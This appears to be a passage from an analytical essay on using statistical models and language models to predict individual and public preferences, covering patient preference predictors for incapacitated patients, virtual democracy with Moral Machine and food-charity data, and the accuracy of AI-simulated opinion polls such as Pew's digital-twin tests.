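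The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. The researchers had to drop scenarios that the surveys didn't cover, and they suspect that the remaining ones were easier, since the surrogates also did better than their usual 68%. Still, the rule matched the surrogates using only each patient's condition and prognosis. Because it uses nothing else, it predicts that nobody in a hopeless coma would want to be kept alive, and is wrong about everyone who would.

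In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version, the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, the predictor would start with a large survey of people's age, gender, religion, education, attitudes and relevant experiences, along with their choices in hypothetical medical scenarios. A statistical model would then relate these characteristics to the choices. A doctor would enter the patient's details and receive a probability for each treatment decision.

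Shalowitz and colleagues had earlier imagined a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who catches pneumonia. They argue that if 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics in that condition, this is strong evidence that he would too. The evidence is strong but probabilistic, so following it for all such men would still give one in ten the wrong treatment.

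### The patient's own words

Earp and colleagues propose a personalised patient preference predictor, or P4, that would base its predictions on information about the individual patient. Developers would fine-tune a language model on text by or about her, such as emails, blog posts, health records and transcripts of conversations with her doctors. She could also answer questions at a check-up about imagined treatments, or play a game that makes her trade one value against another. If she has lost capacity, relatives could answer questions about her. The developers could give a medical questionnaire more weight than a shopping history by training the model on it more times.

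The P4 would estimate which treatment the patient would choose and how she would want others to decide for her, such as how much say her family should have. It should also indicate how certain she was about these preferences and how strongly she held them. In S's case, a P4 might estimate a high chance that she would want the feeding to continue, even if most women like her would not.

Developers can test both predictors the way researchers test relatives, by comparing their predictions with the answers of people who still have capacity. For the population version, they can hold back some survey respondents' answers for testing. For a P4, they need volunteers who supply their personal data and then answer treatment questions that the model has not seen. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) suggests also following people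 who are close to losing capacity. Researchers would compare the model's predictions, based only on earlier data, with what the patients say shortly before losing capacity and, if they recover, afterwards.

Asking patients after they recover is an imperfect test of a prediction, because a serious illness can change what a person wants. It also leaves out the patients for whom a mistake would matter most. If doctors withdraw treatment because of a wrong prediction and the patient dies, the error never appears in the results. Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide* reports on a project that has this limitation. It uses data from Harborview, a hospital in the University of Washington's network, and its researcher can verify a prediction only if the patient survives and later confirms it. The project aims to predict correctly about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as relatives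 already do.

### Recent tests

The first machine-learning version of the population predictor came from a team that included Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who had been sceptical of the P4. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a large European survey on ageing and reported a best average accuracy of 70.6%. The team used conventional machine learning, not a fine-tuned language model. In April 2026, Earp and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet finished and formally tested a detailed prototype of their own proposal. On NUS Medicine's page *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the developers report that an early prototype agreed with participants 86.7% of the time, but this figure does not come from an independent evaluation.

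Researchers have also tested whether a general-purpose language model can predict a patient's treatment choices from earlier ones. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, created 50 artificial patients from the real choices of people with a history of cancer. Each patient answered 48 questions about pairs of treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of living a long time, limits on health, and cost. Given 28 of a patient's answers, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy. Accuracy was 53% with five sample answers and 64% with ten, after which the gains levelled off. GPT-4 was more accurate when the two treatments clearly differed.

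*Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a second study by the same group, tested whether GPT-4 could predict which of two donor kidneys a patient would accept. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues generated 605 artificial patients who made six choices each, and had GPT-4 predict one of the six. It was right 75.5% of the time when it saw one earlier choice and 80.0% when it saw five, so it reached most of its accuracy before it knew much about the individual.

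Cheng and colleagues say their cancer result is comparable to the accuracy of surrogates. But they compared it with published figures for surrogates, since artificial patients have no relatives to answer the same questions. The artificial patients' choices also come from a statistical model of preferences, and real people's choices may be less orderly. GPT-4 is an old model now, and a newer one might do better.

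Not every test has found that examples help. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 of a person's earlier decisions about allocating a kidney to others, and found little or no systematic improvement in predicting further ones. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 82% accuracy when people had to choose and 76% when they could also be undecided, so the examples contained useful information that the language models did not reliably use.

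Starke and Jox had raised a related worry, that a language model might fall back on the views most common in its training data even when the patient's views were unusual. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tests something similar with newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The experimenters added a sentence to a medical case, such as a patient's remark that quality of life matters more than length of life, and had each model recommend a treatment and rate how aggressive it was. Each model had its own default leaning, and the patients' stated values shifted the recommendations unevenly. The models were giving advice rather than predicting choices, but a predictor with a default leaning would do worst for patients who don't share that leaning.

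### Whose reasons count

Critics of the population predictor say it would fail to respect the patient even if it were accurate. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* explains their view that a treatment decision should reflect the patient's own values, not correlations with race, age or income. A man who refuses antibiotics is unlikely to be doing so because other men with PhDs refuse them.

The P4 partly answers this objection because it uses the patient's own words. In an example from Earp and colleagues, a man named John emails a friend that he would never want to live as the friend's father does after a stroke, unable to communicate. A P4 could show relatives the email, and they could judge for themselves how much it matters. Earp and colleagues also warn against holding the P4 to a stricter standard than relatives. If a grandfather told his daughter that he wanted no treatment in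 a coma, doctors would take her word for it even if she had no idea why he felt that way.

That comparison works well for John's email but less well for much of the other data. Grandpa's daughter is reporting something he said. A model that infers a patient's wishes from his browsing history works more like the population predictor, even though the data are his. A fluent paragraph about what he would want may sound equally confident whether it is based on his statements or his browsing history. Earp and colleagues accept that this could lead people to rely too heavily on the model, and suggest that its output should include an estimate of its uncertainty.

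The philosopher Jakob Mainz also objects that many people care about how others find out what they want. S might have wanted the feeding to stop but hated the thought of a computer reading her messages to discover this. Her position would be like that of the colleague with the book. The proposed remedy is to ask people in advance whether they want a P4 and which data it may use.

A patient who gives that permission actually consents to the method, though not to the particular treatment. Shalowitz and colleagues had made a similar suggestion in 2007, that people state in an advance directive whether a surrogate or the predictor should decide. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style go further, suggesting that a P4 could draft a person's advance directive while she is still well. She could then correct and approve it, so the instructions her doctors later followed would be her own.

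However, the tool is mainly for people who left no instructions, and many of them won't have given permission for a P4 either. In their 2024 paper, Earp and colleagues list the options for that case: a surrogate could consent for the patient, developers could use only public information, doctors could go ahead without permission, or doctors could choose not to use a P4. They take no position beyond saying that doctors should at first follow existing law and ethical standards.

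### What patients and families want

*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports that earlier research found strong support among patients for the population version. In 2024, Earp and colleagues said that there was no evidence yet on whether patients would want a P4 instead of, or alongside, their families, and that they were collecting some.

Families might lose their role if a computer takes over the decision. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still give priority to family involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what the patient wants. By contrast, *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* pools four studies and estimates that 53.7% of patients prefer their surrogates to decide. The confidence interval runs from 17% to 90%, so the estimate is nearly useless, and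 it rises to 71% without one outlying study. The survey questions also differ, and a patient can want her daughter to decide while knowing that her daughter may guess wrong.

In interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 supported using a predictor, with conditions. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they decided according to the patient's best interests, not by substituted judgement. A common view was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. Some worried that hospitals might use a predictor to deny expensive care, or that it would be biased against minority groups.

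Most defenders of these tools therefore want them to advise the family. A relative who hears that 90% of similar patients would accept a breathing tube still makes the decision, but may feel less alone with it. A few philosophers would let a predictor replace relatives if it were more accurate and less biased than they are. This would require deciding, as Shalowitz and colleagues put it, whether it matters more which decisions get made or who makes them.

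But advice can also settle a dispute. If S's husband and parents consult a P4 and it predicts that she would want the feeding to stop, one side gains a powerful argument. Nikola Biller-Andorno and others argue that a tool used to question surrogates or resolve their disagreements should demonstrably outperform them. Accuracy of around 70% on survey questions doesn't meet that standard.

### Patients who can speak, and a public that can

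The case for prediction is unusually good here because S cannot answer, somebody has to decide, and the decision mainly affects her own body and life. Predicting her choice doesn't take away one she could make today. In Enoch's terms, she cannot exercise sovereignty, but others can still respect her deep commitments. If a good predictor helps them do that, it would be odd to guess without it.

The first of these conditions fails for many patients on whom a hospital might use the same technology. Even people who have lost the capacity to decide can often express something, and Earp and colleagues say that doctors should ask about their present attitudes. Diego, a fictional patient described by Bonagiri and colleagues, can say a great deal, and his clinic has a cognitive digital twin of him that it keeps updating with new data. Suppose Diego says that involving his family would harm him, and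 the twin predicts otherwise. If he has capacity, his refusal clearly comes first in the order of authority, because a prediction is for when he can't answer for himself.

In practice, the twin could displace Diego without anyone overruling him. Bonagiri and colleagues imagine it predicting that he will drop out of therapy. His clinicians become cautious with him, he trusts them less, and he drops out, so the prediction comes true partly because they acted on it. The twin might also correctly predict that a patient will miss appointments but attribute this to low motivation when the cause is unreliable buses. A conversation would probably have revealed this, but the clinic may see less need for one when the twin's predictions keep coming true.

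Consent to the use of data isn't enough to prevent this. Diego might agree that the clinic can use his therapy notes without realising that it will rehearse conversations on a model of him. Bonagiri and colleagues therefore want separate permissions for collecting the data, building the model, running simulations and acting on them. They also think existing law often applies too late. European data protection law has safeguards for some decisions made solely by automated means, but a therapist who has started to see Diego as unreliable hasn't made a formal decision yet.

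The ministry planning car-free Sundays is in a weaker position than S's doctors on all three conditions. Its residents can answer, and it has time to ask them. The town can also keep its present traffic rules until people have replied, whereas S's doctors must do something about the feeding tube every day. A ministry might have no time to ask during an epidemic or a flood, but a Sunday car rule is not urgent.

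The rule also binds other people. If a model correctly predicts that one resident would welcome quieter streets, that is some reason to give her quieter streets, but it doesn't justify stopping her neighbour from driving. Substituted judgement uses the prediction to decide only the patient's own treatment, although S's family will have to live with the decision and some ethicists think their well-being should count too.

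The ministry's one advantage is that it only needs to be right about the total. A model could misjudge thousands of residents and still get close to 71% if the mistakes in each direction cancelled out, while a correct prediction about somebody else can't make up for a mistake about S. To find out whether the mistakes cancel, the ministry would have to ask a sample of the residents.

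## Learned voters for driverless cars and food donations

The ministry's model estimates a total for the whole town. Another approach, which Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) call virtual democracy in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, is to predict each real person's ballot separately and count the predictions as votes. Researchers ask people to choose between options in sample cases, fit a model of each person's preferences to the answers, and use the models to predict their votes on new cases that they never see. This is appealing because voters need time to think about every new question, and some decisions come up too often or too suddenly for a vote.

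### Votes for a car without brakes

On the Moral Machine website, visitors see a driverless car whose brakes have failed and choose which of two groups it should kill. In one case, the pedestrians crossing on a green light include a doctor and a cat, and the passengers include a girl and an elderly man. Each session has 13 of these choices. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 players, about 14 each, to build a system that could choose for the car.

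They describe each outcome x with 23 numbers, such as how many pregnant women or dogs are in the group and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. They assume that a player gives each of these numbers a weight, β, and that the outcome's value to the player, its utility, is the weighted sum plus some random noise:

U(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₂₃x₂₃ + noise

This is a random-utility model. The noise follows a normal distribution with variance ½, and allows for a player who might answer the same question differently another time. The probability that the player prefers outcome x to outcome z is then

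P(x over z) = Φ(β·x − β·z)

where β·x is the weighted sum without the noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap of 0 into 50% and a gap of 1 into 84%. The formula for reward models works the same way with a slightly different curve. Suppose a player's weights are 0.4 for each person spared and another 0.3 if that person is a child. Sparing three adults scores 1.2 and sparing one child scores 0.7, so the model predicts that she would spare the adults 69% of the time.

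For each player, the researchers find the weights that make the player's recorded choices most probable. A car has no time to consult 1.3 million models in an emergency, so the researchers average all the weights into a single summary model in advance. They then apply a voting rule to the preferences that the summary model implies. They prove that the choice of rule hardly matters, because any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for rising in somebody's ranking, will accept the outcome with the highest score under the average weights. The car can therefore compute one score per outcome and pick the highest. It would do this only if it had no technical way to avoid the accident and the law didn't settle the matter.

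In 3,000 test dilemmas, the summary model agreed with a count over the individual models 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten. These figures measure agreement between models, not agreement with the players. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that nobody knows what the 1.3 million players would have chosen together, so they could only test the learning step on artificial voters whose preferences they had set themselves. The learned models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 choices from each of 20 such voters, and 92.4% of the time with 100 choices from each. The real players supplied about 14 choices each, from which the researchers had to estimate 23 weights.

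They accept that 14 may be too few. Later work got better predictions by assuming that all players' weights come from a common distribution, so that everybody's answers inform each player's model. But this also pulls the models of unusual players towards the average, which resembles Starke and Jox's worry about patients with uncommon views.

Noothigattu and colleagues also expect much of the noise from hasty or ill-informed answers to cancel out. That is plausible if the errors are random, but averaging doesn't remove errors that most players share. The website also omits probabilities and degrees of harm, while a real car could rarely be certain who would die. Even a perfect model of the players would therefore predict their answers to a simpler question than the one a real car faces.

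Researchers have kept using the data. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) treats countries as voters, because models fitted to countries had predicted the answers better than models fitted to individuals. It warns that its results don't show such models are suitable for real applications. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), whose subtitle refers to an approach to "collective consent", uses 137 countries as voters. It excludes countries with fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios and those whose model matches less than half of its own training answers. That threshold is low, since random guessing would match about half. A player who disagrees with most of her compatriots has no separate vote in this system.

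### When a predicted ballot is wrong

Kahng and colleagues studied how a food charity should choose between hundreds of possible recipients for a donation. With few voters and no emergency, they could keep a model of each voter and count the predicted rankings each time. But the voting rule does matter in this approach because some predictions will be wrong, so they looked for rules that would probably give the same result on the predicted rankings as on the true ones.

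They recommend the Borda count. With four options, each voter gives 3 points to their first choice, 2 to the second, 1 to the third and none to the last, and the option with the most points wins. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo rank four possible recipients of a load of bread, and the model makes one mistake about Ben.

| Voter | True ranking | Predicted ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | pantry, shelter, youth club, clinic | the same |
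| Ben | pantry, shelter, youth club, clinic | shelter, pantry, youth club, clinic |
| Cleo | shelter, youth club, clinic, pantry | the same |

On the true rankings, the shelter gets 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 points, the pantry 6, the youth club 4 and the clinic 1. On the predicted rankings, the shelter gets 8 and the pantry 5, and the order stays the same. If the charity instead compares the options in pairs and follows the majority each time, the pantry beats the shelter by two votes to one on the true rankings but loses by two to one on the predicted rankings, so one mistake about one pair changes the winner.

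Borda can go wrong too. If the model had been right about Ben but had put the pantry second in Cleo's ranking, the pantry would have had 8 points and beaten the shelter. The theorem therefore depends on how likely different mistakes are. Kahng and colleagues assume that a predicted ranking becomes less likely with every pair it reverses:

P(predicted ranking) = φ^d / Z

Here d is the number of pairs in the wrong order, φ is a number between 0 and 1 that is smaller for more accurate models, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. They prove that if two options' average Borda scores are far enough apart, the chance that prediction errors reverse their order is at most εⁿ, where n is the number of voters. ε can be any positive number, but a smaller ε requires a wider gap. If the gap is wide enough for ε = 0.5, the chance with twenty voters is less than one in a million.

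By contrast, they show that rules following pairwise majorities, such as the Schulze method, can fail even when the majorities are large. In their example, which resembles the table, most voters put one option first and a rival just behind it, so errors often swap the two. The other voters put the majority's favorite last, so errors rarely lift it above the rival. The errors therefore mostly favor the rival, and with enough voters the wrong result becomes almost certain.

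In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, errors mostly reversed the order of options with close Borda scores. But both the proof and the simulations assume that errors about different voters are independent. If every model overrates large organisations because of how researchers fit it, adding voters doesn't help.

In the table, two of the three voters prefer the pantry to the shelter, but Borda gives the bread to the shelter even when every prediction is right. Someone who thinks the majority should win could accept the theorem's proof and still object to the rule.

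### The food charity

The charity was 412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh, which takes surplus food from shops and other donors and has volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) report in *WeBuildAI* that each of its dispatchers had to place over 100 donations on a busy day. They often chose whatever was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers driving but can leave poorer areas with less. The researchers asked the people involved how to balance shorter drives against the needs of poorer areas.

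The project had 23 participants: three employees of the charity, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six people from donor organisations. All but one were white, which the researchers attribute to recruiting volunteers in Pittsburgh. Participants each took part in up to four or five sessions over a year and were paid $10 an hour.

Participants first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation, given facts such as travel time, local poverty and when each had last received food. The researchers fitted a random-utility model to each person's answers, as Noothigattu and colleagues had done. In a second session, participants wrote their own rules by giving points to each factor. Afterwards, 13 of them answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain the first model. They then answered 50 new questions, which the researchers used to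 test both models. A researcher showed each participant graphs of the two models, without saying which was which, and went through the cases where a model disagreed with the participant or with the other model. The participant then chose the model that represented them better.

Ten of the 15 participants who got this far chose the model trained on their answers, and five chose their own rules. *WeBuildAI* gives test results for 14 of them. The trained models matched 83% of their answers on average, with a range of 56% to 94%, and the written rules matched 78%. Kahng and colleagues assume about 90% for the same project, which looks a bit high.

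One man from a recipient organisation chose his own rules, which matched 76% of his answers, over a trained model that matched 90%. He thought a policy should come from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case answers. His choice was worse for forecasting what he would say, but it may have been the better one for following the commitments he would stand by, much as Enoch's weak-willed Christian Scientist might want doctors to follow his faith and ignore what he would say in a panic. An employee of the charity chose the trained model instead, because she thought it reflected what mattered most in practice. Her written rules favoured poor areas, while her answers gave more weight to travel time. The questions had made her think about daily operations and the rules had made her think about ideals, so the method of asking partly shaped the preferences that the models learned.

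The participants also decided how much each group's votes should count. On average they gave 46% of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Nearly all of them, including the donors, ranked donors last or joint last. Under this split, each employee's model had about eight times the weight of a donor's.

For each new donation, the models rank all possible recipients and a weighted Borda count combines the rankings. A dispatcher sees the top twelve, with each group's average ranking, and makes the final choice. Almost all participants liked this arrangement. One employee said a computer will never know that somebody at a particular place loves peaches and makes peach pies.

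The researchers tested the system on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, on which 0 means every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 means one gets them all. The dispatchers' actual choices scored 68 and the algorithm's scored 42. With the algorithm, the half of the organisations that received least would have had about 20% of the donations instead of 5%. The median trip would have been 5.5 miles instead of 6.15, so in this test a more equal distribution didn't require longer drives. But the algorithm's deliveries were hypothetical, and the researchers applied only some of the constraints that the dispatchers faced.

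Participants mostly judged the process fair, and all of them said that including several groups improved their trust in the algorithm and the charity. One called the Borda count "very democratic". The staff also learned that driving time mattered less to some volunteers than the staff had assumed. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after she saw that its staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, which mattered most to her. She had worked hard on her own model and couldn't tell whether others had done the same. She still trusted the algorithm, though she was glad that a person made the final decision.

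### Whether the answers stay the same

Every model in these projects rests on the assumption that people have fairly stable preferences. Several studies have tested this assumption with choices about who should receive a kidney, another decision that researchers have tried to model. Noothigattu and colleagues describe an early model by Freedman and colleagues, who asked 289 online workers to compare eight simplified types of patient and turned the answers into a weight for each type. A kidney-matching program would use the weights only to break ties between plans that helped the same number of patients. Noothigattu and colleagues object that the weights measure how often people prefer one patient to another, not how much more benefit they see in treating that patient. Even if 90% of people would choose a younger patient over an older one, society doesn't necessarily value the younger one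 nine times as much.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports two experiments, with 30 and 82 participants, that repeated some kidney choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) repeated six choices in every session and also twice within each session. Repeating choices within a session helps to show why answers vary. Someone who gives different answers in one session is probably wavering, while someone who always favours one patient in the first week and always the other in the second may have changed her mind. Participants were steadier on two of the six choices than on the other four.

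If someone wavers and picks Patient A on eight days out of ten, and nothing reveals which days, the best forecast is always "Patient A", which will be right 80% of the time. If the person instead changes their mind between one week and the next, a model fitted to both weeks' answers will represent a position somewhere between the two views, which the person may never have held.

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a kidney and asked them to explain their reasoning. Four changed their opinions during the conversation. Six were unsure of some judgements, and some said more information about the patients might change their decision. Ten treated a factor as having a threshold or some other non-linear effect. For instance, a person might think age matters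 only above 70. A model with a single weight for age can't represent this view, because it treats the step from 30 to 40 the same as the step from 70 to 80.

A more complicated model won't always predict better. The food project's researchers also tried neural networks and decision trees, and the simple weighted sum was the most accurate. But some participants rejected their trained model because it had learned a rule they disagreed with, such as always giving more weight to a larger organisation. Keswani and colleagues argue that a model should match how people reach their moral judgements as well as the judgements themselves. I think this matters more for a model used to cast votes than for one used only to inform decisions, because a voter who asks why her ballot went to Patient B should get a reason she would recognise. Of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed, 13 thought AI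 could be useful in kidney allocation, and 17 wanted it used cautiously, with a lot of human oversight.

### Who agreed to be a voter

The food charity's participants knew that the researchers were building models to vote for them. Most of them inspected their models and chose which one would represent them. Their agreement covered later decisions that nobody would ask them about. They could return to the website, answer more questions and update their models, but they would first have to notice that their views had changed.

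Eight of the 23 participants left before the session in which participants compared and chose their models, but the final algorithm included all 23 models. Four of those eight were from donor organisations, so most of the donors' votes came from models that the donors had never checked in this way. The people who eat the food had no models. Lee and colleagues explain that these people generally don't know how the food reaches them and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. The participants had a say in the algorithm, but they couldn't consent to it on behalf of everyone it affected.

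The Moral Machine's players did not authorise anyone to use their answers as votes. The website was designed to study how people make these decisions, and Noothigattu and colleagues say their work began when they realised they could also use the data to automate them. A player's click is evidence of what she thinks, but telling a researcher which group she would spare is different from instructing a car to kill the other one. She might have thought for longer, or refused to answer, if she had known a car would act on her choice. The players also weren't a sample of the people such a car might hit.

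A car maker writes the rule for crashes long before any particular crash, so there is time to consult the public about it. A defender could compare the public to an unconscious patient, who cannot be consulted, but the comparison holds only in the second before a crash. In this system the whole rule reduces to 23 average weights. A government could publish them, including any weight for a pedestrian's sex or profession, and let a parliament or a referendum reject them before any car used them.

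## Opinion polls with no people in them

The Moral Machine's players never agreed to vote, but each answered about 14 questions. A silicon sample can produce a poll result without anyone answering the poll.

On 19 March 2026 the news site Axios published an interview with Olivia Walton, who founded the maternal health centre at Heartland Forward, a think tank in Arkansas. Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026) included new findings by a firm called Aaru that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses. Aaru had simulated all of the respondents with AI, but Axios didn't mention this, so the findings looked like an ordinary poll result. Axios later added that Aaru is "an AI simulation research firm" and attached an editor's note about the change, but it kept the claim that the findings "show" what a majority of people trust.

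Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) puts trust in physicians at 52.6% and trust in nurses at 52.1%. It also reports that nearly 60% of respondents said they or someone close to them had complications in pregnancy or childbirth. The respondents were simulated, so this figure is an estimate of how many real people would report such complications. The estimate could be good, but a reader would naturally take it for testimony from real people.

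In a press release, Heartland Forward (2026) presented the simulated support for federal funding, longer Medicaid coverage and paid leave as "A Clear National Mandate". A mandate is authority that voters grant and could have refused. A survey of real people wouldn't have produced a mandate either, but its respondents could have said no.

Criticism followed quickly. In the New York Times, *It's Called Silicon Sampling, and It's Going to Ruin Public Opinion Polling* (Weatherby and Recht, 2026) complained that the findings "were made up". Leif Weatherby directs the Digital Theory Lab at New York University, and Benjamin Recht is a professor of electrical engineering and computer sciences at Berkeley. The polling site FiftyPlusOne announced that it would exclude simulated results from its averages. Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* noted that Aaru had recently reached a valuation of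 $1 billion.

In July the same campaign paid for a survey of 1,001 real registered voters. According to Axios' *Poll* (2026), 77% of them said that maternal health in America needs to improve, and 13 of the 15 policies in the survey had at least 80% support. The questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but Aaru's finding of broad support was probably right. After the interviewers gave the voters some facts about deaths in childbirth, the 77% rose to 86%. So even with real respondents, the campaign had to choose between voters' opinions before and after they heard the facts.

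### How to make a silicon sample

A researcher starts with a table showing how many people in the population have each combination of characteristics, such as being a woman aged 30 to 44 who has a degree, lives in Ohio and voted for Trump in 2024. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* uses a table with 21 million combinations. The researcher draws perhaps 1,000 people per state from the table, with common combinations drawn more often, and a program turns each one into a persona prompt followed by the survey question.

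If the model gives a persona a 60% chance of saying yes, the researcher can record the 60%, draw an answer at random with those odds, or take the most likely answer. With 1,000 similar personas, the first two methods produce about 60% support for the proposal. The third produces 100%, because it counts every persona as a yes and ignores the 40% chance that each would say no.

Finally, researchers count the answers, usually after weighting them as a pollster would. With digital twins, they can also compare each twin's answers with those of the person it simulates.

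### The early results

Argyle and colleagues introduced silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They gave a language model descriptions of thousands of real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and had it predict how each one had voted between 2012 and 2020. According to Verasight, the predictions matched the participants' actual votes 90% of the time. That accuracy is impressive, but American votes are unusually easy to predict because most people who identify with a party vote for its candidate. Verasight also warns that many tests of this kind can't distinguish skill from memory, because they use elections and surveys that the model may have read about in training.

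*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (Bisbee and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatGPT's answers with those of real respondents on questions that ask people to rate a group or politician on a scale from cold to warm. The average ratings were remarkably similar, but the simulated answers varied much less from one person to the next. When the researchers calculated how ratings depended on characteristics like age or party, the simulated data would often have led them to different conclusions than the real data would have. The same prompt also gave different results over a period of three months, so a change between two simulated polls could come from a software update rather than a change in public opinion.

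Park and colleagues tried to improve on short descriptions in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave a language model the transcript of a person's interview before it answered as that person. The result that people usually quote is that these agents were 85% accurate on questions from the General Social Survey, a large American survey of attitudes. However, the agents did not match 85% of people's answers. They matched about 69%. Participants had also retaken the survey two weeks later, and had given the same answer as before about 81% of the time. Park and colleagues divided the first figure by the second:

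0.69 / 0.81 ≈ 0.85

The division makes some sense, because nobody can perfectly predict a person whose answers vary. But it doesn't measure how close the agents came to the best possible score. The waverer from earlier picks Patient A on eight days out of ten, so the best forecaster gets her right 80% of the time. The chance that she gives the same answer on two separate days is only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. Dividing 80 by 68 gives about 118%, so a good forecaster can score over 100% on this measure.

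The interviews did help, since agents given only demographic information scored about 71% on the same measure. But each interview took two hours, and silicon sampling is supposed to save that work.

### Pew's digital twins

The Pew Research Center, which runs a panel of randomly selected American adults, tested the method in 2026. It gave digital twins of its panelists the questions from three surveys that the panelists had already completed in January, March and April. The January test used 6,700 people, because running the model for all 8,512 would have cost too much, and the other two used 3,398 and 4,981.

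Each twin started from an unusually detailed profile. According to Pew Research Center's account of the methods, it included the person's age, income, county, religious attendance, past votes and similar facts, plus 71 of their answers to a 2025 political survey, such as whether most people can be trusted. A separate model then wrote a short "expert reflection" on what these facts might imply about the person. The main model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, answered questions one at a time in the role of that person, with its earlier answers included in the prompt to help it stay consistent. Twins of panelists who had taken the survey in Spanish also took it in Spanish.

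Smith (2026) reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the simulated percentages differed from the real ones by an average of 12 points across nearly 300 questions, and by more than 15 points on 28% of them. The twins were especially inaccurate for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A ministry would rarely know as much about its residents as Pew knew about its panelists. If Aaru's simulation was off by anything like 12 points, its 52.6% figure can't establish that a majority of people trust their doctors.

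The simulated public's answers also varied far too little. When the survey asked whether the United States or China benefits more from their trade, 98% of the twins chose China, compared with 42% of the real respondents. Pew Research Center reports that another 24% of real adults thought both countries benefit equally, 19% weren't sure and 10% chose the United States. At least a few real respondents chose each answer to every question, but 47% of the questions had at least one answer that no twin chose. Even the twins' answers about simple facts of their lives were too uniform. For example, 1% said they had visited ten or more foreign countries, compared with 13% of real adults.

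This matters more for consent than it might for market research. A company launching a drink can overlook the people who hate it, but a government asking what people would accept needs to know who would refuse and why. In the real January survey, 11% of adults thought abortion should be illegal in all cases. Claude Opus 4.6's figure was 0%, which left out the people who would object most strongly to a permissive law.

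Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) compares Claude with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on the January questions. The average errors were 11.4 points for Claude and 13.3 for GPT, but the two models did well on almost entirely different questions. For example, 69% of real adults were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 70% in Claude's results and 100% in GPT's. Pew doesn't give a cause, but GPT may have answered "dissatisfied" every time because it rated that answer likelier for everyone. On whether most big issues have clear solutions, GPT was almost exactly right and Claude was about 30 points too low.

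GPT's answers tended to fall at the ends of a scale, such as "extremely", while Claude's tended toward the middle. GPT's estimate was that 88% of Trump's 2024 voters approved of him very strongly, compared with Claude's estimate of 46% and a real figure of 65%. A politician could therefore see Republican support as strong or lukewarm depending on which company's model they used.

The twins also did not reflect a change in opinion. Between January and April, approval of Trump among real adults fell from 37% to 34%. In Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026), the simulated figure is 46% both times, close to his real approval at the start of his term. Simulated approval was about right among Democrats, but among Republicans it was still 88% in April, when real approval had dropped to 69%. A model's training data ends at a fixed date, so unless someone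 gives it newer information, it is least reliable when opinion has recently changed.

Pew's test has limits. It ran the models on a low reasoning setting, and it simulated individuals even though earlier research had found that models are generally more accurate when they estimate a percentage for the whole population directly. Pew simulated individuals to see where the method fails, and because a direct estimate can't be broken down into consistent results for each group. It also expects that newer models could make smaller errors.

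Other studies of digital twins have reached similar conclusions. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study in which the twins didn't yet replicate the views of the people they were modeled on. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) refers to "Five Systematic Distortions" in its subtitle.

### How a good predictor gets the majority wrong

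A forecaster can predict most people's views correctly and still be wrong about which side has the majority. Suppose 540 of every 1,000 residents support the ministry's Sunday rule and 460 oppose it.

One predictor correctly classifies 85% of the people on each side. It counts 459 of the 540 supporters correctly and mistakes 69 of the 460 opponents for supporters, so it reports 528 in favour, or 52.8%. This is lower than the true figure of 54%, but still a majority.

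Another predictor is right about 80% of supporters and 90% of opponents, so it classifies 846 of the 1,000 people correctly, also about 85%. But it counts only 432 of the 540 supporters, plus 46 of the 460 opponents, as supporters. It therefore puts support at 47.8%, and the rule appears to have lost.

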